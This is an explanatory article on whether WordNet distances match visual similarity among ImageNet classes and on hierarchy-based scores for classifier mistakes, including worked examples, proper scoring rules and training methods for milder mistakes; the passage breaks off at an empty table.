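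The rank correlation between WordNet similarity and visual similarity was low, at 0.23. Part of it is trivial, because the pairs included each class with itself, and a measure that only records whether two classes are the same reached 0.17. When Brust and Denzler shuffled the classes within the hierarchy, the correlation disappeared, which shows that WordNet contributes something. With confusion as the only visual measure, WordNet similarity reached 0.39 and the trivial measure 0.21. Confusion is arguably the fairer test, since the other visual measures compare edges and pixels and would miss most of what makes a person say that two animals look alike. Even so, a correlation of 0.39 leaves much of the ranking of pairs by visual similarity unexplained.

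Brust and Denzler give the orchid and the sunflower as an example of a pair that is close in WordNet but looks different. Both are flowers, but they have little else in common in most pictures. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) gives an example of the opposite case, the soccer ball and the football helmet, which are both in ImageNet-1k. The path between them in WordNet is long, but a comparison based on a network's outputs puts them close together. Both are round and hard. The same comparison largely agreed with WordNet on the nearest neighbours of the Egyptian cat, but disagreed sharply on those of mushroom and red wine.

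The worst disagreements that Brust and Denzler found were of another kind. All three paired "forest" with an animal, and the animals usually had something like a forest behind them. A picture of a deer among trees shows both a deer and a forest, so the problem is mainly that a single noun has to describe the whole picture, rather than how WordNet arranges the nouns. Brust and Denzler suggest that fuller descriptions would agree better with appearance, since "a deer standing in a forest" is much closer in meaning to a description of a forest than "deer" is to "forest".

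A later experiment with people supports them. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), one group judged how similar 100 photographs of natural scenes were to one another, and another group did the same for captions of those photographs. The two sets of judgements had a rank correlation of 0.78. The comparison with 0.23 isn't exact, because this experiment used people's judgements of captions rather than distances in WordNet, but captions evidently keep much of what class names leave out.

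Backgrounds also matter in the most recent test. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from pictures of other classes. They wanted to know whether a classifier does worse as the object and the background become less related, and for that they needed a distance between classes. They took it from the last layer of ten trained classifiers, where each class i has a list of weights u(i):

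D(i, j) = 1 − u(i) · u(j) / (‖u(i)‖ ‖u(j)‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is close to 1 when the classifier uses the same features to recognize both classes. Bersch and colleagues averaged over the ten classifiers and found that accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew in all 35 models they tested, by 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the least similar. Distances from WordNet gave a "qualitatively different" curve.

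A distance taken from classifiers could predict what classifiers do simply because of where it comes from, so Bersch and colleagues repeated the test with distances based on networks that had learned from pictures without labels. The steady fall remained. Their setting is hard for WordNet, though. In their classifier-based distance, the nearest neighbours of "coral reef" are sea creatures, which live on reefs, while WordNet classes a reef as a geological formation and the creatures as animals.

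### Trees grown from a model's own similarities

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, built class hierarchies for 13 vision-language models from the models' own embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pictures and texts in a form that can be compared directly, so these models can classify a picture by finding the closest class description. Schwalbe and colleagues computed an average embedding for each class, then repeatedly joined the two most similar classes and replaced them with their average until all classes were joined under one root. They did this once with picture embeddings and once with text embeddings, for class lists ranging from 10 classes to ImageNet's 1,000.

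They compared the trees with SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO, three large catalogues of general concepts. WordNet supplied the names for the branching points. A link in the tree got full marks if the catalogue had the same link or skipped at most one level, fewer marks if it skipped more, and none if the catalogue had no such path.

Image embeddings were better for classification, by 22 percentage points on average, but the trees from text agreed slightly better with the catalogues. That advantage was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than half its spread of 0.032. As an example of the errors that images can cause, a tree for ten classes puts the bird next to the deer.

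Across models and datasets, more accurate models tended to agree less with human taxonomies. The correlation between accuracy and agreement was about −0.45 for SUMO and between −0.2 and −0.3 for the other two. These modest correlations don't prove that models become accurate by abandoning human categories, but they are a reason not to assume that a more accurate model groups its classes more as people do. Agreement is also limited because the trees split into exactly two branches at every branching point, which human taxonomies rarely do.

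### Where likeness holds and where it fails

Monkeys learn to sort pictures without knowing English, so their successes and failures help show which categories a learner can pick up from appearance alone. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026), a commentary in the journal *eLife*, explains how such an experiment works. A learner sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be bird against fish, pink against grey, or flying against swimming. A penguin helps to tell these rules apart, because a learner who picked up "bird" will put it with the flamingo, while one who picked up "swims" will put it with the tuna.

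Monkeys correctly applied many rules to new pictures, including the distinction between animate and inanimate things, but failed on categories that depend on human culture. Wang writes that in this respect they behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. This fits the confusion matrices, in which animals and artefacts form the two clearest blocks, and the fact that "devices" have no visible feature in common.

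WordNet uses the same "is a kind of" link whether a category is based on ancestry or on use. Hounds are a kind of dog because of their ancestry, and related animals usually have similar bodies. Ornaments, in Miller's example, are grouped by what people do with them. Deselaers and Ferrari saw the difference when they measured the average squared distance between the most typical picture of each category and the other pictures in it. The categories that a single picture represented best were specific natural ones, such as rift valley (0.13) and Atlantic manta, a large ray (0.15). The worst were man-made things that share a function. Grate came last at 0.82, since grates come in many patterns and cover all sorts of objects.

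Some artefacts that are close in WordNet also look alike. Wheeled vehicles, for example, share a shape because they all need wheels. WordNet groups living things by descent, which usually but not always matches appearance. The killer whale and the great white shark, both classes in ImageNet-1k, have much the same outline and both swim in blue water, but WordNet places the whale with the mammals, closer to the beagle than to the shark.

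For the 398 animal classes, distance in WordNet is a fair guide to visual similarity, with exceptions such as the whale. For the 518 artefact classes, its reliability depends on the branch. A low penalty for mistaking one wheeled vehicle for another makes visual sense. But two devices may share only a broad purpose, and then a low penalty for confusing them is justified only if confusing things with similar uses does less harm.

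## How can a mistake be scored by its distance in the hierarchy?

A graded score replaces the 0 or 1 of flat accuracy with a number that grows as the predicted class gets further from the recorded one in the hierarchy. Researchers use several such scores. The same mistakes usually count as small or large under all of them, but how much worse one mistake is than another depends on the score, and some pairs of mistakes are ranked differently by different scores.

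A classifier could mistake a photograph labelled "golden retriever" for a Labrador retriever, a tabby cat or a container ship. The diagram shows the part of WordNet that connects these four classes, with each concept's depth (its number of steps below "entity") in brackets. It keeps only the longest route to the root, as in the 1,816-node tree that Hilfiker and colleagues use.

```
entity (0) → physical entity (1) → object (2) → whole (3)
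│
├─ artifact (4) → instrumentality (5) → conveyance (6)
│    → vehicle (7) → craft (8) → vessel (9) → ship (10)
│    → cargo ship (11) → CONTAINER SHIP (12)
│
└─ living thing (4) → organism (5) → animal (6)
     → chordate (7) → vertebrate (8) → mammal (9)
     → placental mammal (10) → carnivore (11)
     │
     ├─ feline (12) → cat (13) → domestic cat (14)
     │    → TABBY (15)
     │
     └─ canine (12) → dog (13) → hunting dog (14)
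          → sporting dog (15) → retriever (16)
          │
          ├─ GOLDEN RETRIEVER (17)
          └─ LABRADOR RETRIEVER (17)
```

### Heights, paths and shared ancestors

For their hierarchical error, the ILSVRC organisers used the same distance as Deng and colleagues in 2010, the height of the lowest common ancestor (the longest path from it down to a class):

error(x, y) = height(LCA(x, y))

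A correct answer scores 0, because a class has nothing below it and so has height 0. Mistaking a golden retriever for a Labrador retriever scores 1, the height of "retriever", where the two classes meet. Mistaking it for a tabby scores 7, because those classes meet at "carnivore", and the longest paths down from there, such as the one to the English springer (a spaniel), have seven steps. Mistaking it for a container ship scores 15, the height of "whole", where those two classes meet.

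Tree-induced error counts the edges on the path between the two classes:

edges(x, y) = depth(x) + depth(y) − 2 · depth(LCA(x, y))

This gives 2 for the Labrador, 10 for the tabby and 23 for the container ship. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision–Language Models*, report it together with an "LCA error", which is easy to confuse with the ILSVRC error. Their LCA error is the larger of the two distances from the classes up to their common ancestor, so it doesn't depend on what else lies below that ancestor. The definition comes from earlier work on the same kind of model, including *Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2024).

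A third approach compares sets of ancestors. Let A be the true class together with everything above it, and let B be the same for the predicted class. Then

precision = |A ∩ B| / |B|

recall = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The golden retriever's set has 18 members and the tabby's has 16. They share the 12 concepts from entity to carnivore, so precision is 12/16, recall is 12/18 and the Jaccard overlap is 12/22. The sets have to include the classes themselves, because otherwise the two retrievers would have identical sets and mistaking one for the other would get a perfect score.

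| Score for a golden retriever | Labrador | Tabby | Container ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of common ancestor (ILSVRC) | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Larger distance to common ancestor | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Edges between the classes | 2 | 10 | 23 |
| Hierarchical precision | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Hierarchical recall | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

All six measures rank the three mistakes in the same order, but they differ in how much worse they score one mistake than another. The tabby mistake counts seven times as much as the Labrador mistake by height, and five times as much by edges. Precision and recall also depend on the direction of the mistake. Calling the golden retriever a tabby gives a precision of 0.75, while calling the tabby a golden retriever gives 0.67, because the golden retriever has more ancestors.

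In practice, the measures often give similar results. When Luo and colleagues compared eleven models on ImageNet, the model with the highest accuracy also ranked first on edges, LCA error, precision, recall and Jaccard overlap.

### When the scores disagree

Other pairs of classes produce real disagreement. Suppose one model classifies a golden retriever as a German shepherd, and another classifies a tabby as a brown bear.

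| Mistake | Height | Edges | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever taken for a German shepherd | 5 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Tabby taken for a brown bear | 7 | 6 | 0.67 |

Confusing the cat with the bear is the worse mistake by height, confusing the two dogs is worse by edge count, and the two mistakes are equally bad by Jaccard overlap. Most people would presumably forgive confusing the two dogs more readily, but the edge count penalises it more because WordNet has so many levels between "dog" and a breed.

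Height has a different weakness in that it can depend on classes unrelated to the mistake. Carnivore has height 7 only because WordNet divides spaniels so finely. If ImageNet-1k had a single class for spaniels, carnivore's height would fall to 6, and taking a cat for a bear would count as a smaller mistake.

A node's height is also not proportional to the number of classes below it. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, repeat a warning from Deng and colleagues that one should read heights as logarithms, because the number of classes below a node grows roughly exponentially with its height. There are five classes under retriever (height 1), 158 under carnivore (height 7) and more than 900 under "whole" (height 15). The number of classes thus grows about 30-fold from height 1 to 7, but only about sixfold from 7 to 15. Bertinetto and colleagues also tried Jiang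 and Conrath's distance, which depends on how much material falls under each concept, and saw no meaningful difference in their results.

### From single mistakes to a model's score

A benchmark needs one number per model. One can average the height over all pictures, with 0 for every correct answer, or over the mistakes alone, which gives the mistake severity. The two are linked:

average over all pictures = error rate × mistake severity

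If a model misclassifies 20% of pictures and its mistakes have an average severity of 7, its average severity over all pictures is 1.4. If the severity of mistakes hardly differs between models, the average over all pictures will rank them in much the same order as flat accuracy does.

Mistake severity can get worse when a model improves, so it is only informative alongside the error rate. Suppose a model makes 80 mistakes of height 1 and 20 of height 15, for a severity of 3.8. If it learns to avoid 60 of the small mistakes, its severity rises to 8, though it has made no new mistakes.

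Bertinetto and colleagues also average the height over a model's k most probable classes. With k = 5, even a perfect classifier can't score 0, since four of its five answers have to be wrong. The best possible list for a golden retriever contains the five retriever classes and scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8. The order within the list doesn't affect the score, so a classifier that wrongly puts the Labrador first also scores 0.8. The probabilities don't affect it either. A classifier that gives the golden retriever a probability of 0.99, followed by Labrador, flat-coated retriever, tabby and container ship, scores 4.8, which is worse than the score of the classifier that put the Labrador first.

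### How the tree changes the distances

All of the distances so far depend on keeping only the longest route to the root. The diagram leaves out domestic animal, the second parent of both dog and domestic cat. If it is included, the path from golden retriever to tabby is 7 edges long instead of 10. Keeping only the shortest routes would also change the dog's relation to the wolf, because the dog would no longer be under canine.

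| Edges from golden retriever to | Longest routes kept | Full graph | Shortest routes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Timber wolf | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Whether a golden retriever is closer to a wolf or to a cat thus depends on a choice made during data preparation. In the full graph, the golden retriever and the tabby have no single lowest common ancestor, because carnivore and domestic animal both lie above them and neither lies above the other. Jaccard overlap is less sensitive here, since adding domestic animal to both sets raises it only from 0.55 to 0.57.

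Bertinetto and colleagues also kept the longest routes, but they removed general concepts with a single child. In the example, this would remove living thing, chordate and cargo ship, reducing the distance to the container ship from 23 edges to 20. The distances to the Labrador and the tabby would stay the same.

Bertinetto and colleagues also had to move three classes in their tree by hand. The root should have been "physical entity", but WordNet places bubble, traffic sign and traffic light under abstract concepts such as sphere and sign, so the only ancestor they shared with the other classes was "entity". Without the change, mistaking a soap bubble for a balloon would count as worse than mistaking a dog for a ship.

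Their finished tree covers 608 ImageNet classes and has a height of 13. In the tree used by Hilfiker and colleagues, mistaking a hot dog for a hook scores 17. Hierarchical distances from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same tree.

### Scoring the probabilities

A distance based only on a classifier's top prediction discards nearly all the information in its probabilities. Statisticians judge probabilities with scoring rules, which they developed largely for weather and other forecasts. A scoring rule S(p, i) assigns a number to the reported probabilities p once the outcome i is known, and here a lower number is better.

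Suppose that q holds the true probabilities of the labels for pictures of a certain kind. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every other report p,

Σᵢ qᵢ · S(q, i) < Σᵢ qᵢ · S(p, i)

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, any misreporting of a model's probabilities makes its expected score worse. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, misreporting never improves the expected score but sometimes leaves it unchanged. Top-1 and top-5 error are proper but not strictly proper, because a model can raise its highest probability from 0.46 to 0.99 without changing either error, as long as the ranking stays the same.

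Two common strictly proper rules are the logarithmic score, −log pᵢ, and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). Neither uses the hierarchy. Hilfiker and colleagues prove that the hierarchical distances, which do use it, are not even proper.

Their proof uses a tree with three classes. Classes a and b share a parent of height 1, and c hangs directly from the root, which has height 2. One can think of a and b as two retrievers and c as a ship. Let the true probabilities be 34% for a, 30% for b and 36% for c. An honest model names c, the most probable class, and is wrong 64% of the time at a cost of 2, so its expected error is 1.28. A model that swaps the probabilities of a and c names a instead. Its expected error is

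0.30 × 1 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.02

The model that gives the dishonest report scores better. Averaging the distance over all the reported probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because a model can then improve its expected score by assigning probability 1 to a single class. The table gives the expected score of three reports, and its last column uses the score that Hilfiker and colleagues propose instead.

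| Reported probabilities (a, b, c) | Height of first answer | Average number of edges | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34%, 30%, 36% (honest) | 1.28 | 1.790 | 0.895 |
| 36%, 30%, 34% | 1.02 | 1.786 | 0.896 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.02 | 1.680 | 1.680 |

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. If confusing a retriever with a ship is twice as bad as confusing two retrievers, then a is the sensible answer, and its low expected height is a fair score. The height is misleading only when one uses it to judge the model's probabilities, or to compare a model that names its most probable class with one that names the class with the lowest expected height. Hilfiker and colleagues point out that earlier researchers lowered the hierarchical distance of trained models simply by re-ranking their answers by expected height, without the models learning anything new.

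### The Resistance score

On a tree, the Resistance score is

S(p, i) = Σⱼ pⱼ · d(i, j) − ½ · Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ · pₖ · d(j, k)

where d is the number of edges between two classes. The first sum is the average distance from the true class, which on its own rewards false certainty. The second sum corrects this. It is the average distance between two classes drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, and subtracting half of it gives credit for admitting doubt.

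The formula becomes simple if a model divides its probability between the true class and one wrong class. If the wrong class has probability p and is d edges away, the first term is p·d and the second is p(1 − p)·d, which leaves

S = p² · d

A model that gives the golden retriever 80% and the Labrador 20% scores 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. If the 20% goes to the tabby instead, the score is 0.40, and if it goes to the container ship, the score is 0.92. The Brier score is 0.08 in all three cases. If the tree had no levels between the root and the classes, every pair would be two edges apart and the Resistance score would rank models exactly as the Brier score does.

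The resistance score takes its name from electrical circuits. If every edge is a one-unit resistor, the resistance between two nodes of a tree equals the number of edges between them. In a graph with several routes between two nodes, current can flow along all of them, so the resistance is lower. The score could therefore be computed on the unpruned WordNet, where some nodes have two parents, though Hilfiker and colleagues used the pruned tree for ImageNet. They also define a Diffusion score for graphs, with a setting that shifts the emphasis from finding the exact node to finding the right cluster.

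Another strictly proper score for trees is hierarchical cross-entropy, which Bertinetto and colleagues introduced for training classifiers. It splits the logarithmic score into one term for each step from the root down to the true class:

HXE = −Σ exp(−α · depth(c)) · log p(c | parent of c)

The sum runs over the true class and all its ancestors except the root, and p(c | parent of c) is the share of the parent's probability that falls under c. With α = 0, the result is the ordinary logarithmic score. With α = 0.5, which Hilfiker and colleagues used, each step down multiplies the weight by about 0.6, so doubt between a living thing and an artifact weighs about 650 times as much as equal doubt between two retrievers. Because the hierarchy is unevenly deep, doubt between siblings also varies in weight. A folding chair and a rocking chair are siblings, as the two retrievers are, but they are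 closer to the root, so doubt between them weighs dozens of times as much as doubt between the retrievers.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for ImageNet's pictures, so Hilfiker and colleagues first tested their scores on a problem where they could compute them. They simulated epidemics in a social network of 34 people and collected 852 runs that ended in the same pattern of infections. The share of these runs that each person had started gave the true probability that this person was the source. An error based on the distance between the most likely source and the real one averaged 0.920 both for the true probabilities and for two estimates that were far too confident. The Resistance score was 0.362 for the true probabilities and 0.401 and 0.434 for the overconfident estimates.

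### Ten classifiers on ImageNet

Hilfiker and colleagues then ran ten trained classifiers on the validation set. Four of them have similar top-1 errors despite their different designs. ConvNeXt-Tiny and EfficientNet-B2 are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Swin-Tiny and ViT-S/16 are transformers, which divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another. Lower is better in every column of the table.

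| Classifier | Top-1 error | Height, first answer | Height, top five | Brier | HXE | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 17.9% | 1.335 | 6.468 | 0.263 | 0.048 | 1.011 |
| Swin-Tiny | 18.6% | 1.391 | 6.320 | 0.274 | 0.049 | 1.057 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 20.7% | 1.570 | 6.190 | 0.301 | 0.055 | 1.177 |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.2% | 1.603 | 5.974 | 0.299 | 0.044 | 1.103 |

The Resistance score changes the order only at the bottom, where ViT-S/16 overtakes EfficientNet-B2. The hierarchy doesn't fully explain this change, since the Brier score doesn't use the hierarchy and also ranks ViT-S/16 higher. ViT-S/16 makes slightly more mistakes than EfficientNet-B2 but assigns better probabilities. Across all ten classifiers, the Resistance score and top-1 error have a rank correlation of 0.99.

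Ranking all ten classifiers by the height of their first answers gives the same order as ranking them by top-1 error. Dividing the height by the error rate gives mistake severity, which ranges only from about 7.5 to 8.2, so differences in error rate determine the ranking.

Hierarchical cross-entropy changes the ranking more, moving ViT-S/16 from last place among the four to first. Across all ten networks, its rank correlation with top-1 error is 0.79. The average height over the top five answers exactly reverses the order of the four, and across the ten it is almost uncorrelated with top-1 error (−0.07). It also ranks ResNet-50 last, although ResNet-50 has the third-lowest top-1 error. Hilfiker and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The network concentrates its probability on one class and scatters the little that remains, but the average counts all five answers equally. These results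 come from one set of trained weights per design, so they describe these ten networks and not the designs in general.

The differences between the scores are clearer on single pictures. For a photograph of a tabby, ResNet-50 gives the correct class a probability of 58.5%, while Swin-Tiny wrongly puts tiger cat first and gives tabby 30.8%. ResNet-50 does better on flat accuracy and the Brier score. But Swin-Tiny puts 83% of its probability on cats of some kind, against 70% for ResNet-50, and it does better on the Resistance score and hierarchical cross-entropy.

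These two scores can also disagree. For a photograph of a hot dog, ViT-S/16 gives 76% to bagel and less than 1% to hot dog. Swin-Tiny puts hook first with 22% and gives hot dog 17%. Hierarchical cross-entropy is lower for ViT-S/16, because bagels and hot dogs are both food. The Resistance score is lower for Swin-Tiny, because it gave the right class a much higher probability. Both scores are strictly proper, so the choice between them depends on whether the right general category or the exact class matters more.

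None of these scores can properly handle an image that shows two objects but has only one label. One photograph shows a dog next to a moped, and its label is vizsla, a breed of hunting dog. ViT-S/16 assigns a probability of 43% to vizsla and most of the rest to other hunting dogs. ConvNeXt-Tiny assigns 49% to vizsla, 14% to moped and 6% to motor scooter. The hierarchical scores penalise ConvNeXt-Tiny for including moped, which is far from vizsla in WordNet, even though the moped is plainly in the picture. When Hilfiker and colleagues treated vizsla and moped as equally correct, ConvNeXt-Tiny did better than ViT-S/16 on every score. They expect such cases to average out because relatively few of ImageNet's labels are ambiguous, but confirming that assumption requires checking the labels themselves.

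## Do hierarchy-based scores tell us more than flat accuracy?

In the first two contests, the ILSVRC organisers computed three errors for each entry: top-1, top-5 and the hierarchical error, which averages the height of the lowest common ancestor over all pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues report that all three ranked the entries in the same order. From 2012 the organisers therefore used only top-5 error, because it was the simplest and suited the dataset best. AlexNet's makers reported only flat scores that year, and Bertinetto and colleagues recount that later work on neural networks did the same.

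If a hierarchy-based score always ranks classifiers in the same order as flat accuracy, it doesn't help choose a winner. But the organisers' finding covers only two contests, both held before neural networks became dominant. Later researchers asked whether it still holds, and whether networks can be trained to make milder mistakes.

### Fewer mistakes of much the same kind

Bertinetto and colleagues ran a series of well-known networks on ImageNet-1k and sorted each one's mistakes by height. The newer networks had much lower top-1 error than the older ones, but the distribution of heights had hardly changed. When a newer network was wrong, it was about as likely as an older one to be far off. They also drew random pairs of ImageNet pictures and found a clearly different distribution of heights, so the dataset alone doesn't explain why the networks' mistakes are so similar.

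This result explains why the organisers saw the hierarchical and flat scores agree on the order of the classifiers. If the severity of mistakes stays the same, only the error rate can change the order. The organisers took the agreement as a reason to drop the hierarchical score. To Bertinetto and colleagues, it suggested that a decade of progress had done almost nothing to make mistakes less severe, at least partly because so few people had trained networks to do so.

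Later measurements show that severity does change a little. Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, trained nine networks on iNaturalist-19, which contains photographs of 1,010 species and uses a biological taxonomy instead of WordNet. As accuracy rose from 45.9% to 75.1%, severity fell from 2.89 to 2.10, with only one pair of networks out of order. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, found a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy and low severity among 36 networks trained on ImageNet's labels, though the differences in severity were small. Among networks trained in the same way, then, severity either hardly changes or improves along with accuracy, so it gives nearly the same ranking as accuracy does.

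### Two ways to train for milder mistakes

Ordinary training lowers −log p(true class) for each training picture. If the true class is "golden retriever" and a network gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is the same whether the other 0.5 goes to "Labrador" or "container ship". Bertinetto and colleagues changed this in two ways.

The first is to train on hierarchical cross-entropy, the score that Hilfiker and colleagues later used to compare finished networks. The network needs no change because the probability of each step down the tree can be computed from its ordinary output. For example, the probability of the step from sporting dog to retriever is the total probability of all the retrievers divided by the total for all the sporting dogs. Training then penalizes a mistake near the root more than one near the breeds, and a larger α increases the difference.

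The second method, soft labels, changes the target instead. The usual target for a picture is 1 for the true class C and 0 for all others. The soft target gives every class A a share that shrinks with its distance from C:

target(A) = exp(−β · d(A, C)) / Σ_B exp(−β · d(B, C))

Here d is the height of the common ancestor divided by the height of the whole tree, and training minimizes −Σ target(A) · log p(A). The 608-class ImageNet tree has height 13, so a class whose common ancestor with the true class is at height 1 gets a tenth of the true class's share if β is 30, and two thirds if β is 5. Low values of β flatten the target drastically. With β = 4, even the most distant class gets 1.8% of the true class's share, and with 607 other classes, the true class can get at most about 8% of the total.

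Bertinetto and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, with each method. These are the results on the 608 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Top-1 error | Mistake severity | Height per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.7% | 6.98 | 2.21 |
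| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The stronger settings lowered severity by about 0.4, less than half a level of the tree, and raised the error rate by almost six points. The weaker settings had little effect. On iNaturalist-19, the weaker settings lowered severity from 2.43 to about 2.34 with no loss of accuracy. The stronger ones again raised the error rate, from 44% to between 52% and 56%.

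To test whether any hierarchy would work, Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the nodes of the tree, trained new networks on the shuffled tree and used it to measure how severe their mistakes were. The mistakes were much more severe than with the original tree. Apparently, a network can learn to keep its mistakes within a group only if the group's members share visible features, as they often do in WordNet.

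At several settings, the networks trained with the shuffled tree had a lower top-1 error than those trained with the real one. This is odd, because meaningless groups should do more harm than sensible ones. Bertinetto and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the real hierarchy stops a network from exploiting coincidences in the data that lower the error but generalise badly.

### Does a lower severity mean better mistakes?

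With the stronger settings, the average mistake got milder, but the last column of the table shows that the average height over all pictures went up. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) argue in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that this happens because severity is averaged only over mistakes, so a network can lower it by making more mild mistakes.

Severity, measured as the average height per mistake, improves whenever a classifier adds mistakes that are milder than its previous average. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 pictures wrong, at an average height of 6. The heights add up to 120, or 1.2 per picture. If it then also gets ten pictures wrong that it used to get right, each at height 1, the total rises to 130, which is 4.33 per mistake and 1.3 per picture. Severity has improved by more than a quarter, although the classifier makes 50% more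 mistakes and none of the old ones has become milder.

The results of Bertinetto and colleagues fit this pattern. Per 100 pictures, the heights of the mistakes add up to about 220 for the ordinary network and 245 for hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.5. Keeping all of the ordinary network's mistakes and adding 5.7 new ones with an average height of 4.4 would give the same figures. Averages can't prove that this happened, but Karthik and colleagues also counted the mistakes at each height and found that, for the strongest settings of both methods, the number of severe mistakes stayed roughly the same while the number of mild ones grew. When they averaged over all pictures, none of the earlier methods was significantly better than ordinary training.

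Training on the hierarchy also made the networks' probabilities less reliable. Karthik and colleagues measured the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it was right. On the ImageNet classes, the gap was 1.6 percentage points for ordinary training, 6.3 for hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.6 and 57 for soft labels with β = 4. The large gap for soft labels is expected, because these targets never give the true class more than 8%. A standard correction, which rescales the raw scores by a constant chosen on separate images, reduced that gap to 11 points, still far worse than ordinary training.

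### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

Karthik and colleagues propose leaving the training alone and changing how the network picks its answer. Instead of the most probable class, it gives the class k with the lowest expected cost:

R(k) = Σⱼ cost(k, j) · p(j)

The penalty for confusing classes k and j is the height of their lowest common ancestor. The idea is standard, and Deng and colleagues had applied it to the classifiers of 2010.

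Suppose a network assigns a photograph probabilities of 40% for tabby, 30% for golden retriever, 20% for Labrador retriever and 10% for German shepherd. In the WordNet hierarchy, the lowest common ancestor of tabby and any of the three dog classes has height 7. The lowest common ancestor of the two retrievers has height 1, and that of German shepherd and either retriever has height 5.

| Answer | Expected height |
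|---|---|
| Tabby | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 |
| Golden retriever | 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5 |
| Labrador retriever | 0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.6 |
| German shepherd | 0.4 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.3 |

The usual rule gives "tabby" and the new one "golden retriever", because the network thinks that the animal is probably a dog.

The two rules can differ only when the network is unsure. Karthik and colleagues prove that, in any tree, a class with a probability p above 0.5 also has the lowest expected height. This class and any rival meet at some height h. If the truth lies outside the sub-tree below that point, both answers have the same height. Cases inside the sub-tree add at least h · p to the rival's expected height, since the first class is correct with probability p. They add at most h · (1 − p) to the first class's expected height, which is less because p is above 0.5.

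Neural networks often give their first answer a probability above 50%, so the rule seldom changes it. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) applied the rule to an ordinary network on the 608 ImageNet classes. Top-1 error rose from 30.6% to 30.7%, while severity fell from 7.05 to 6.99 and the height per picture from 2.16 to 2.14. The order of the remaining answers changed much more. The average height fell from 5.67 to 4.95 over the first five answers, and from 7.17 to 6.11 over the first twenty. The rule therefore gives users who look through a ranked list fewer absurd entries, but the improvement is negligible for those who see only one answer.

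The rule needs reliable probabilities. When Garg and colleagues applied it to a network trained with soft labels at β = 4, top-1 error rose from 39% to 83%, perhaps because the probabilities were too flat.

Karthik and colleagues' rule for choosing answers doesn't need a sensible hierarchy to lower the distance score. When they randomly reassigned the classes to the end points of the tree, the rule still greatly reduced the average height of the top answers, measured in the shuffled tree. Networks trained on the shuffled hierarchy did much worse. A low distance score can therefore just mean that somebody chose the answers to suit the score. It isn't evidence that the network has learned the hierarchy or that the hierarchy is worth learning.

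Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025), in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, extended the approach to other hierarchical scores, each with its own best rule for choosing an answer. On ImageNet and iNaturalist classes, using each score's best rule improved most scores by 1% to 5% over the average of the usual rules, and mistake severity by about 10%. The advantage grew when they blurred the pictures and the networks became less certain. So two studies comparing the same networks on the same score can get different results because they choose answers differently.

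### Milder mistakes at the same accuracy

A fair test of a training method is whether it makes mistakes less severe at the same error rate. Garg and colleagues aimed for this. They attached a classifier for each level of the hierarchy to the same network and trained the coarser ones to agree with the finer ones, so the probability of "dog", for example, should match the summed probabilities of the breeds. They also trained the weights for each group to be closer to those of its members and further from those of other groups.

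On iNaturalist-19, severity fell from 2.39 to 2.28 while the error rate stayed at 36.4%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, it fell from 2.35 to 2.24, also without losing accuracy. These improvements are real but small. On the ImageNet classes, severity went from 7.05 to 7.03, which is within the variation between runs, so the method did not help on the hierarchy that, of the three, is closest to ImageNet-1k's.

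Garg and colleagues also criticise the average over all pictures, which Karthik and colleagues prefer. Every correct answer adds a zero to that average, so it reflects the number of mistakes a model makes much more than their severity. They also found that most of the 608 classes have no other class within height 1. For those classes, even the mildest possible mistake scores 2 or more, which makes improvement harder to see.

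Jain and colleagues lowered both the error rate and the severity of errors by training a second network to recognise only the parent groups. They multiplied the first network's probability for each class by the second network's probability for its parent, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. If the second network gives the correct parent the highest probability, this can't lower the probability of the true class, because the divisor used in rescaling is a weighted average of the parents' probabilities and so never exceeds the highest of them.

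| Collection | Networks | Top-1 error | Mistake severity |
|---|---|---|---|
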